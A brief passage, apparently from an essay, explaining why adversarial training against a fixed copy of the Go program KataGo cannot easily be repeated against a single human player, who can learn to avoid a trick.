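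The same caution applies to the amateurs who beat the Go adversary. It had trained against KataGo, and no one has trained an adversary on millions of games against a single person. That experiment would be hard to run even in principle, because a person who loses to a trick can learn to avoid it in the next game, while the copy of KataGo used in training was fixed.
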